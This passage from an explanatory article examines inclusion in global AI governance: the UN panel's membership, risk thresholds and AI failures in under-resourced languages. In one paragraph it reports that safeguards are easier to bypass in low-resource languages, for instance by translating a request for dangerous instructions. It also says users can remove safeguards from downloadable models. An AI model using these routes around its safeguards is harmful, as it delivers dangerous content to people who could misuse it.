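During the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over its work and the choice of experts. Richer countries opposed this because they feared political interference. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in those talks, sees a need for both scientific independence and political legitimacy. Independence protects scientists from governments that dislike their findings, but it also gives countries with few well-known AI researchers less say over who assesses their risks.

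Eight of the UN panel's 40 members are listed under African countries, a larger share than in the Safety Report, where three of the 29 nominating countries are African. Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* objects that more than two-thirds of the UN panel's members come from the Global North or hold dual nationality. The official list gives only one country for each member, and about half the members are listed under countries in Europe, North America or the richer parts of Asia and the Pacific, so the claim depends on second nationalities that the list doesn't show. But several members listed under poorer countries work in rich ones. For example, the members listed under Nigeria and Senegal teach at universities in Canada and the United States.

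Another obstacle is that meetings in Geneva and New York create costs and visa problems for some participants, as Chatham House points out. The human rights group ARTICLE 19 worries that inclusion could be merely symbolic, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*.

Even a perfectly representative panel would have to rely on research that covers some places and kinds of work more than others. The UN panel reports that studies of AI's effects come mainly from rich, English-speaking places, and that economists concentrate on large firms and formal jobs. If street traders in Kampala lost customers to AI, for example, the loss would not appear in payroll data.

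Financial thresholds can also hide such losses. The Delphi study, whose panel came mostly from Europe and North America, counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic. Rwanda's economy produces roughly $14 billion a year, so a disaster that wiped out a year's output there would fall far below that threshold.

AI systems can fail dangerously in other languages in ways that English-speaking testers could miss. In Tigrinya, which at least seven million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Users can also get around safeguards more easily in some languages with little training data, according to a UN panel brief from November 2026 summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. This should worry safety researchers everywhere, because an English speaker who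 wants dangerous instructions could have the request translated. The panel recommends developing tests with native speakers so that countries can check models for themselves.

For many poorer countries, being left out of AI is also a risk. In his foreword to the Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, connects AI safety with fair access to computing power and data. Models that anyone can download help, because a country can keep sensitive data at home and a foreign company can't withdraw access. The UN panel warns that users can also remove these models' safeguards, and that developers can't stop misuse after release. A health ministry in a poor country could reasonably accept that risk to get a diagnostic tool it controls, while a security official elsewhere might read the same evidence and want to restrict the model.
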